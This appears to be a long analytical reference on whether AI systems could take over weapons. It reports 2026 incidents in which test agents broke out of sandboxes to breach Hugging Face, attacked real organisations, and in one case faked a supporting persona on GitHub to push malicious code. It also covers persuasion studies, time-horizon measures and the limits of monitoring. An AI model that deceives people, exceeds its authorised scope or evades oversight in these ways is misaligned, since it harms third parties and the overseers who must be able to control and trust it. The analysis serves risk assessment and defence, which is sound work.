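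Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for the investigation and set the dates it could cover, which ended on 13 July. The investigation therefore left out the following week, when agents gained administrator access to a group of servers in OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI's defences produced warnings, but people did not act on them in time. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but decided to let the test continue. OpenAI began to contain the agents only on 19 and 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals.

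Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

Hugging Face was a real business with security staff, so breaking into it is much stronger evidence than succeeding on a cyber range. But it was also exposed, because its website has to accept and process files from strangers and some of its users' credentials were already public. OpenAI's test network was better separated from the internet. The agents still got out of it, but they started inside and used a connection that OpenAI had chosen to allow.

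### Other incidents in 2026

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents took actions against real people and organisations during tests on cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute had given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. The most serious attempt was to slip malicious code into a public software project, partly through fake identities. A project maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

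Attacks on suppliers can threaten even isolated networks, because those networks run software made elsewhere. If an agent could plant a flaw in a program that a military contractor later installed, it wouldn't have to cross the gap between the internet and the military network on its own. The flaw would still have to get past the contractor's checks, and the agent might have no way to send further instructions once the software was inside.

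Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. The breaches add to the evidence that current models can break into ordinary organisations' networks, but they are weaker evidence that a model could escape a correctly configured test or enter a network with no outside connection.

All of these incidents involved agents in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is relevant to how often such attacks will happen by accident, but less so to what a state could do, since a state with its own model can choose its safeguards.

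### How the breached targets compare with NC3

| | Hugging Face and OpenAI's research network | American NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the internet | Hugging Face was open to the public; OpenAI's sandboxes had an indirect route out | Separation protects launch systems, but data also travels over phone lines, undersea cables and commercial satellites |
| Passwords and codes | Some were public, and agents found others on the servers they entered | Secret launch codes, which crews check against their own |
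| Software and equipment | Widely used programs that anyone can study | Much old, specialised equipment, with newer digital systems replacing it |
| People watching | Staff saw warnings but let the test continue | Trained and vetted staff; how quickly they would spot an intruder is secret |
| What full control of a computer gives an intruder | Data, more passwords and the ability to run any program | Possibly false data or lost communications; a launch still needs a valid order and the actions of a crew |

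Launch codes are the most important difference. Agents at Hugging Face didn't have to guess passwords because they could find working ones. An agent could find launch codes this way only if someone had stored them on a computer it could reach.

The comparison is less reassuring about monitoring. OpenAI employs skilled engineers and knew it was testing dangerous abilities, yet its staff misjudged an alert three weeks before they began to contain the agents. Military staff have stricter procedures and more reason to suspect an intruder, but the results of their exercises are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much better they would do.

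An intruder would probably also have less opportunity to practise on a nuclear communications system. Agents probed OpenAI's package server for about two months, from May to July, and an early mistake that crashed it delayed them by only a few days. A crash in a nuclear communications system would probably lead to an immediate investigation and a change of equipment or codes.

### Does this weaken confidence in nuclear systems?

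One reason for worry is that American officials want to use more commercial technology in nuclear command, and models of the Mythos and Astra class can find unknown flaws in commercial products within hours or days. A flaw in a common operating system is also a flaw in any military computer that runs it. Militaries often can't update these computers quickly because they have to test each change first.

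In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believed its sandboxes were isolated, but it had allowed one service to connect to the outside because the work required it. NC3 also depends on outside links, and an official who says that a network is isolated may not know about all of them.

Governments could lose confidence in their communications even if nobody breaks in. When the launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with its missiles in 2010, the Air Force blamed faulty equipment. If this happened today during a crisis, officers would have to consider whether an AI-assisted intruder had caused it, and they might have little time to find out. A government that doubted its communications might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost the ability to command them.

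The argument for confidence in these networks is that every known break-in by an AI agent used an existing connection. Without one, even an agent that is very good at finding flaws would need a person or a supplier to carry its software in. Flaws in old and specialised equipment are also harder to find, because the agent can't download a copy to study. Even with full control of a computer, it would still have to get past the codes, the crews and the locks on the weapons.

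Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI had staff use several of them to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and the staff found and fixed several real ones. The owner of a secret network can give a model full access to it, which an attacker would first have to gain. This advantage helps only if the owner uses the model and fixes the flaws it finds.

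There is a strong case that current AI systems could not launch a weapon by breaking into a protected network. The case is weaker that they could not disrupt communications or feed false data into a warning system, because the networks behind those functions have more outside connections.

We can't tell from existing tests how much weaker AI agents are against actively defended networks. In May 2026, AISI said it was developing ranges with active defences. If an agent could start outside such a range, get in and finish without being caught, that would be much better evidence about military networks than any published result so far.

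## Deceiving and persuading the people who hold access

An AI that can't break into a system may still get in if someone with access admits it, either by mistake or because the AI has persuaded them. The Turing test matters more here than in any other part of a weapons takeover, because it measures whether a machine can make someone believe they are talking to a human. But the AI also needs that person to do something, such as hand over a password or approve a change to a program, and the test doesn't measure whether it can get them to do it.

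### Persuasion against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, several of them from AISI, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved people than that chat did.

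| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average at the researchers' expense, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

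In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control chat. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

The effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less for a break-in than for an election, because an intruder may need only a few minutes of cooperation.

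The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, the lead disappeared.

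The extra information didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

These results concern opinions and small gifts. A 13-point shift would move someone from 40 to 53 on a policy question, which is a much smaller effect than getting a guard to break a rule they know matters.

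### Fraud and false identities

An experiment on romance scams comes closer to what an intruder would need, because it combined a false identity with a request. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners for a week. The researchers said both were people, but one was an AI system. Each partner eventually asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

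Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Real deception can be easier than passing a Turing test in one respect, because the victim of a fraud usually has no reason to look for a machine, whereas the judge in a test knows there is one to find.

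The study is small, and the two compliance rates amount to about ten people and four, a difference of about six. Most participants came from a university, had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and risked nothing by installing the app. The human partners were trained stand-ins for scammers. The study is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week with someone who isn't looking for deception, but weak evidence that it does so better than an experienced criminal.

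AI also makes this kind of deception cheap. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly through text conversations. An intruder with a capable model could hold as many of these conversations as they could pay for, without recruiting anyone.

Commercial models do little to prevent this. Gressel and colleagues gave three of them a human character to play and asked 300 times whether they were AI. They never admitted it. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ten widely available models to run a small advance-payment scam. Eight did so in almost every conversation, and only Grok refused every time. In 472 of the 1,200 conversations, the model recognised the scam in its messages or reasoning, which usually but not always stopped it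 from going ahead.

AI systems have been less convincing in speech than in text, as their failures in the spoken Turing tests showed, but very short clips are harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls, some in human voices and some in artificial ones, and were worse at telling them apart than if they had guessed. An artificial voice that people would detect in a longer conversation may therefore still fool them at the start of a call.

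### The agent that invented a supporter

In those experiments, people told the AI to persuade or deceive. In July 2026, agents in AISI's hacking tests acted against real people without being told to do either, in an incident AISI reported in August.

The worst case involved an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 that was assigned to find protected data in a simulated network. The agent tried to reach the data by planting malicious code in a real program on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It first researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

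Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the proposed change while looking for projects to improve his CV, and posted a warning that it hid malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the code.

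Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by them, and the maintainer refused the code. According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

Demir believed that he had caught a human hacker, "because it was clearly lying to me". The agent had in effect passed an unplanned Turing test, but its attack still failed. Demir rejected the code because of what it would do, and his mistake about who had written it did not affect that decision.

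Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it (21%), and these made up all but one of the runs with such actions. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe they had to exceed the task's limits to solve it, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had been given everything they needed.

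AISI could not say how far the agent understood that its targets were real people, but follow-up tests suggest that understanding this might not have stopped it. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. When Anthropic restarted the attack from its middle or later stages, Mythos 5 stopped on its own 2% of the time. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped 5% of the time.

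The incident is therefore evidence about an agent's propensity to deceive as well as its capability. An agent with an unrelated goal can start deceiving people without anyone suggesting it, at least when its safeguards are off and the task is hard. The incident is weaker evidence about skill, since a student and a volunteer maintainer were enough to stop the attack.

### Why nuclear crews are harder to persuade

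An AI would have to reach a nuclear crew before it could deceive or persuade them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication can keep even a very persuasive system from reaching its targets.

If an AI system did reach the launch crew, its main advantage would be of little use. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments won by supplying more claims than a person could during several minutes of back-and-forth conversation. A launch crew checks the code in an order against the one they hold, and arguments don't affect whether the codes match.

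Several people would also have to believe a false order. Suppose a launch needs four officers in two launch centres, and each is as likely to follow a false order as the students were to install an app for the AI (46%). If they decided independently, all four would comply about 4% of the time (0.46⁴ ≈ 0.045). The real figure should be far lower, because officers are trained to refuse orders they can't verify, and their agreement would not be enough without valid codes.

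The people in these experiments were also probably easier to persuade than nuclear crews, because they had volunteered to talk to a stranger and had little to lose by agreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts, and officers work with people they know.

These arguments rest on how the procedures are meant to work. Outsiders don't know how often crews take shortcuts, and no public experiment has tested whether an AI can deceive or persuade people with this training. The president is also a partial exception, because whether a launch is justified is open to argument.

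### Contractors, suppliers and other officials

Many people with some connection to weapons do decide whom to trust through conversation. A contractor's employees answer emails from people they have never met, and a help desk resets passwords for callers who sound convincing. Officials who schedule maintenance, buy equipment and pass on reports can't launch weapons, but they may have information or passwords that would help an intruder gain more access.

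To launch a weapon, an AI system would have to convince every member of a small group, but to get into a contractor's office network, it may need to fool only one of many employees. In an invented example, if each of 100 employees had a 2% chance of falling for a false message, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance would be lower if the first person to notice the fraud warned the others.

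Personal details make such messages somewhat more convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails designed to trick a particular reader. People said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the most personalised emails 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently with a real email. But the results suggest that a message can fool some readers without much research behind it.

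Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Reuters cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian spies gained sweeping access to American government networks through one company's tampered software. The agent in the AISI incident attempted the same kind of attack on a much smaller target, and its attempt depended on persuading one maintainer. But access to government office networks is not the same as access to launch systems, and public accounts of SolarWinds don't show that an attacker could use the same route to fire a weapon.

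The protection that works for nuclear crews can also work for these people. A help desk can call an employee back on a known number before it resets a password, and a supplier can require someone to test every change, whoever proposes it. With such checks, it matters less whether staff can recognise a machine. The checks also take time, so ordinary organisations apply them less consistently than missile crews do.

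### Does a Turing test measure danger?

An intruder can do a great deal without seeming human, so a machine's failure to pass as human doesn't show that it is far from taking over weapons, contrary to the argument that opened this reference. Software can shut down a communications link without talking to anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and software flaws, and no step of the attack depended on anyone mistaking them for people.

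An AI does not need to seem human to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but its effect on their opinions fell by 4.2 points. The version that wrote nearly 300 words in under a second was more persuasive, though it would be easy to identify in a Turing test. The researchers also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been shown to make them less persuasive.

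Passing the Turing test does not show that a machine is close to commanding weapons either. GPT-4.5 passed the short version of the test in research first published in 2025, but no model finished AISI's 32-step network attack until April 2026. Officials also have more reason to check than Turing test judges do, because approving a false request may end their careers, while a judge loses nothing by being wrong.

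A system that passes the Turing test can keep up a false identity with someone who is looking for a machine. That skill would help an intruder get a contractor's password or a maintainer's approval, so people in those jobs have reason to stop relying on whether a message sounds human.

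## Carrying out long operations without human help

An AI that had obtained a contractor's password or a maintainer's approval would still have to carry out most of an operation against a weapon, with nobody to correct its mistakes. Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but they still fail too often to complete a long chain of steps reliably, unless they can retry without anyone noticing.

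### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, which AISI also uses to measure hacking ability. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

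METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, k sets the steepness, and h is the 50% horizon, the time at which P is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which P is 0.8.

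Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes k about 0.59. The curve predicts that the model will complete 74% of two-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks, though METR has few tasks long enough to check the 40-hour prediction.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is often similar.

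METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new employee or a freelancer, because the people it times don't know the project beforehand. This makes the horizons a poor guide to what an agent could do in an experienced employee's job. That matters less for taking over weapons, because an intruder in a secret network would also be new to it.

### The strongest models METR has measured

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values for the first three models below, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The last row is METR's estimate, added in May, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

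| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | About 3 hours |

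The 80% horizon matters more for an operation with many steps, and it is far shorter than the 50% horizon. It barely changed between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon doubled. That difference may be due to chance, since the intervals are so wide, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the long run.

Even an 80% success rate is low for an operation as delicate as an attack on a military network. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% would give a horizon of about 19 seconds. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows that a model with a horizon of several hours may be near-perfectly reliable only on very short tasks.

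METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. When it released the set in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more; the other times are estimates. In June, METR produced three different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and warned that none of them was robust.

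### Measurements since September 2026

On 20 November, METR released new results that added longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

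At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. They would grow only 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, which covered 2019 to early 2025. A familiar weakness of the new figures is that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a test task.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design tests of AI systems that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of these tests useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

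*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous outside analyst, suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. It reran the calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or too low, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

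The other check is whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier than it looked. For longer tasks, difficulty does rise at a close to steady rate with the logarithm of human time, so the same criticism doesn't apply to growth beyond half an hour.

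### Why real work goes worse

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on the tasks their own researchers assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

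The best models succeed about half the time at something like a week's work on METR's tasks, and at a few hours' work on OpenAI's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

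The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A company's researchers know their projects, so they finish a given task faster than the newcomers whom METR times, and the task counts as shorter. Naam says this could account for up to a tenfold difference. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for vague or impossible requests. A large gap would remain after allowing for familiarity, most likely because real tasks often have no automatic check that the work is right.

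An agent that wrongly marks a step as finished will build on the mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain errors that people must correct. An agent trying to take over a weapon would have no supervisor to correct its errors.

How much of this applies to seizing weapons depends on the stage of the operation. The network part resembles METR's tasks, because a computer usually responds at once when a command works. Other parts require judging whether an officer has become suspicious or whether undocumented equipment is ready to fire, which is closer to the work that agents do badly.

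METR's tasks also differ from real work in that few of them punish mistakes and none involves other agents, according to METR's own list of differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An intruder faces defenders who react, which makes the operation harder, but it may also have allies that make it easier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board, so a new agent could continue from where others had stopped. A single agent's time horizon may therefore underestimate what a large group can do over several weeks.

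### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose an operation has n steps, and an agent succeeds at each with probability p. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the operation, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. With ten steps and an 80% chance of success at each, the agent completes the operation only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step test in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 96% per step. At that rate, a model would finish a 100-step operation only about 2% of the time. To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of 99.3% per step.

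Both assumptions are wrong. Steps are often not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a system is likely to fail at several of them. Agents can also recover from failure. If the agent in the ten-step example can retry each failed step once, its chance of success per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing all ten from 11% to 66%. In this example, a modest ability to notice and correct errors helps more than a large improvement in first-attempt success.

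Restarting the whole operation helps as well, and an attacker might run several attempts at once on different computers.

But retries help less if an agent keeps failing for the same reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it completes 50% of all these tasks on the first attempt, but only 66% within five attempts. If it instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, it would complete 97% within five attempts.

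### How detection removes the advantage

Retrying works on a test range because failures have no consequences. In a guarded network, each failure may alert someone. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of leading to discovery and ending the operation. If the agent retries until it either succeeds or is caught, its chance of completing the step is p / (p + (1 − p)d). The table applies this formula to ten steps, with p at 80%.

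| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 11% |

An agent that is right only 80% of the time can therefore be almost certain to succeed against an unwatched target, but will usually fail if guards notice every error. The calculation favors the agent because it leaves out the chance that a successful step also gives the agent away. It also assumes that the agent has unlimited time.

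Real values of d for military networks are secret. In Irregular's tests, Astra avoided detection in about half of the tasks designed to measure this, which suggests that the strongest models would be noticed if they failed repeatedly. However, an alarm counts in this calculation only if someone follows it up, and in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw warnings weeks before they acted.

The longer an operation lasts, the more chances defenders have to interrupt it by accident, for example by changing a password, replacing a computer or installing an update. The agent then has to repeat earlier steps, with the same risk of discovery as before.

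### Loss of control and self-replication

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, defines "loss of control" as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could happen without the AI using or controlling any weapons.

The report concludes that current systems show early signs of the abilities that would allow loss of control, but can't yet avoid oversight, carry out long plans, and stop people from taking countermeasures dependably enough. Experts disagree widely about how likely systems are to become able to do so. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and Astra, so its judgement on long plans is based on weaker models than those now in use. Later evidence has weakened its case on long plans more than its case on countermeasures, because OpenAI was able to contain its agents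 once it decided to.

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to computers its owner doesn't control, would make countermeasures harder because switching off the original would not end the operation. AISI tests the separate skills this would need, such as obtaining computing power. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to 2025.

AISI cautions that the tests use simplified conditions and that success on them doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. The chance of failure also grows with each step a model must complete. If replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

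A model that copied itself would also need powerful machines. The LLaMA model that passed the short Turing test has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The model would then have to keep the machines' owner from noticing the load or the bill.

A long operation doesn't require self-replication, though. OpenAI's agents kept going for weeks on the company's own computers because the people in charge of them didn't intervene.

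### Going beyond the task unasked

These measurements describe an agent's capability, not its propensity to start such an operation on its own. The results on propensity from late 2026 are hard to reconcile.

In September, AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the agent went outside its task and completed an attack on a software supplier that nobody had asked it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

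The figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds. Astra's figure could be nearly five times as high even if both models started such attacks equally often and Astra simply finished more of them. The cause hardly matters to the people who own the target, but it matters a good deal for predicting what future models will do, because a rise that comes from skill will probably continue as models improve, even if their inclinations stay the same.

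OpenAI reported almost the opposite result when it launched Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Astra never did, and OpenAI described it as its "most aligned model".

Both results can be true, because the tests used different situations. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already knew about, so Astra may have learned to behave well in situations of that kind but not in others. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. AISI's result deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether the tendency exists, because a single test can show that a model sometimes behaves badly, and good behavior in a different test doesn't disprove that.

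In late September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has little reason to invent a problem that stops it from releasing a model. The problem had also come back after Astra's predecessor scored a perfect 0% on OpenAI's own test, so newer models don't necessarily behave better.

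OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The blogger thezvi considers it "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and says that it commonly drifts beyond what the user intended. He also finds it very good at producing work that an automatic grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's opinion, based partly on other users' complaints, and doesn't establish how often the model does something dangerous.

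Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. The rating is the company's judgement of its own product, and the outside evaluation published with it neither supports nor contradicts that judgement. METR (2026) spent 10 working days testing Opus 5.5 on five tasks, mainly to find out how much the model might speed up AI research, and stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

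### Whether agents aim to gain weapons

None of this shows that an AI system has tried to gain weapons. Where investigators have identified a reason for an agent's unauthorised actions, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task or get a better score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. The agent that invented a supporter on GitHub was looking for data it had been told to find.

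Some researchers worry that agents will come to seek power for its own sake, or because power is useful for almost any goal. The published cases are weak evidence for the first possibility. They fit the second somewhat better, since the agents gathered passwords and access they had no permission to use. But the agents did so for immediate, specific goals, and the reports give no sign of plans beyond the test.

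An agent could interfere with a weapon without having any goal related to weapons. If it were working on a military network and a weapon's control system seemed to hold something it needed, the same tendency to exceed instructions that led other agents to Hugging Face could lead it into that system. This is more likely to disrupt the system than to launch anything, because a launch takes many deliberate steps that would not help the agent finish an unrelated task.

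## Weapons that already navigate and select targets by software

The last obstacle to seizing a weapon is its physical hardware. A nuclear missile can't be launched unless people carry out the required steps, but many other weapons don't need anyone to physically operate them once they are switched on. Software steers them, and in some it also picks the target and fires. These weapons are examples of delegation, because states chose to build them this way, but they also matter for seizure, because an intruder who controlled the software would control what the weapon does.

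### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on such weapons, defines them in almost the same words. Under its definition, a weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can call off an attack.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. Much of the confusion comes from treating four functions as one. Navigation is getting to a place. Target recognition is identifying an object, for example as a tank or a tractor. Target selection is choosing which object to attack, and the fourth function is the decision to fire. A cruise missile that finds its own way to coordinates chosen by a planner automates navigation but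 not target selection.

Some existing weapons automate all four. War on the Rocks notes that autonomous systems have defended bases and ships for decades. One is the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that has protected ships since 1980. In its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles by radar, judges from their speed and path whether they are a threat, and shoots at those that are. The crew decides when to switch this mode on. The job is narrow, since almost nothing except a missile flies straight at a warship that fast.

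| System | Steering | Recognising the target | Selecting the target | Deciding to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Software aims the gun | Software | Software | Software, once the crew switches it on |
| Ukrainian drone with final-approach software | A person, then software | A person | A person | A person |
| X-62A, 2023 tests | Software | Not tested | Set in advance by the testers | No real weapons |
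| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Software, following a person's orders | Not public | A person, according to the Pentagon | A person, according to the Pentagon |

### Attack drones in Ukraine

The operator of a small attack drone usually flies it by watching video from its camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link close to the target. Since at least 2024, Ukrainian forces have fitted some drones with software for the final approach. The operator finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. The software follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

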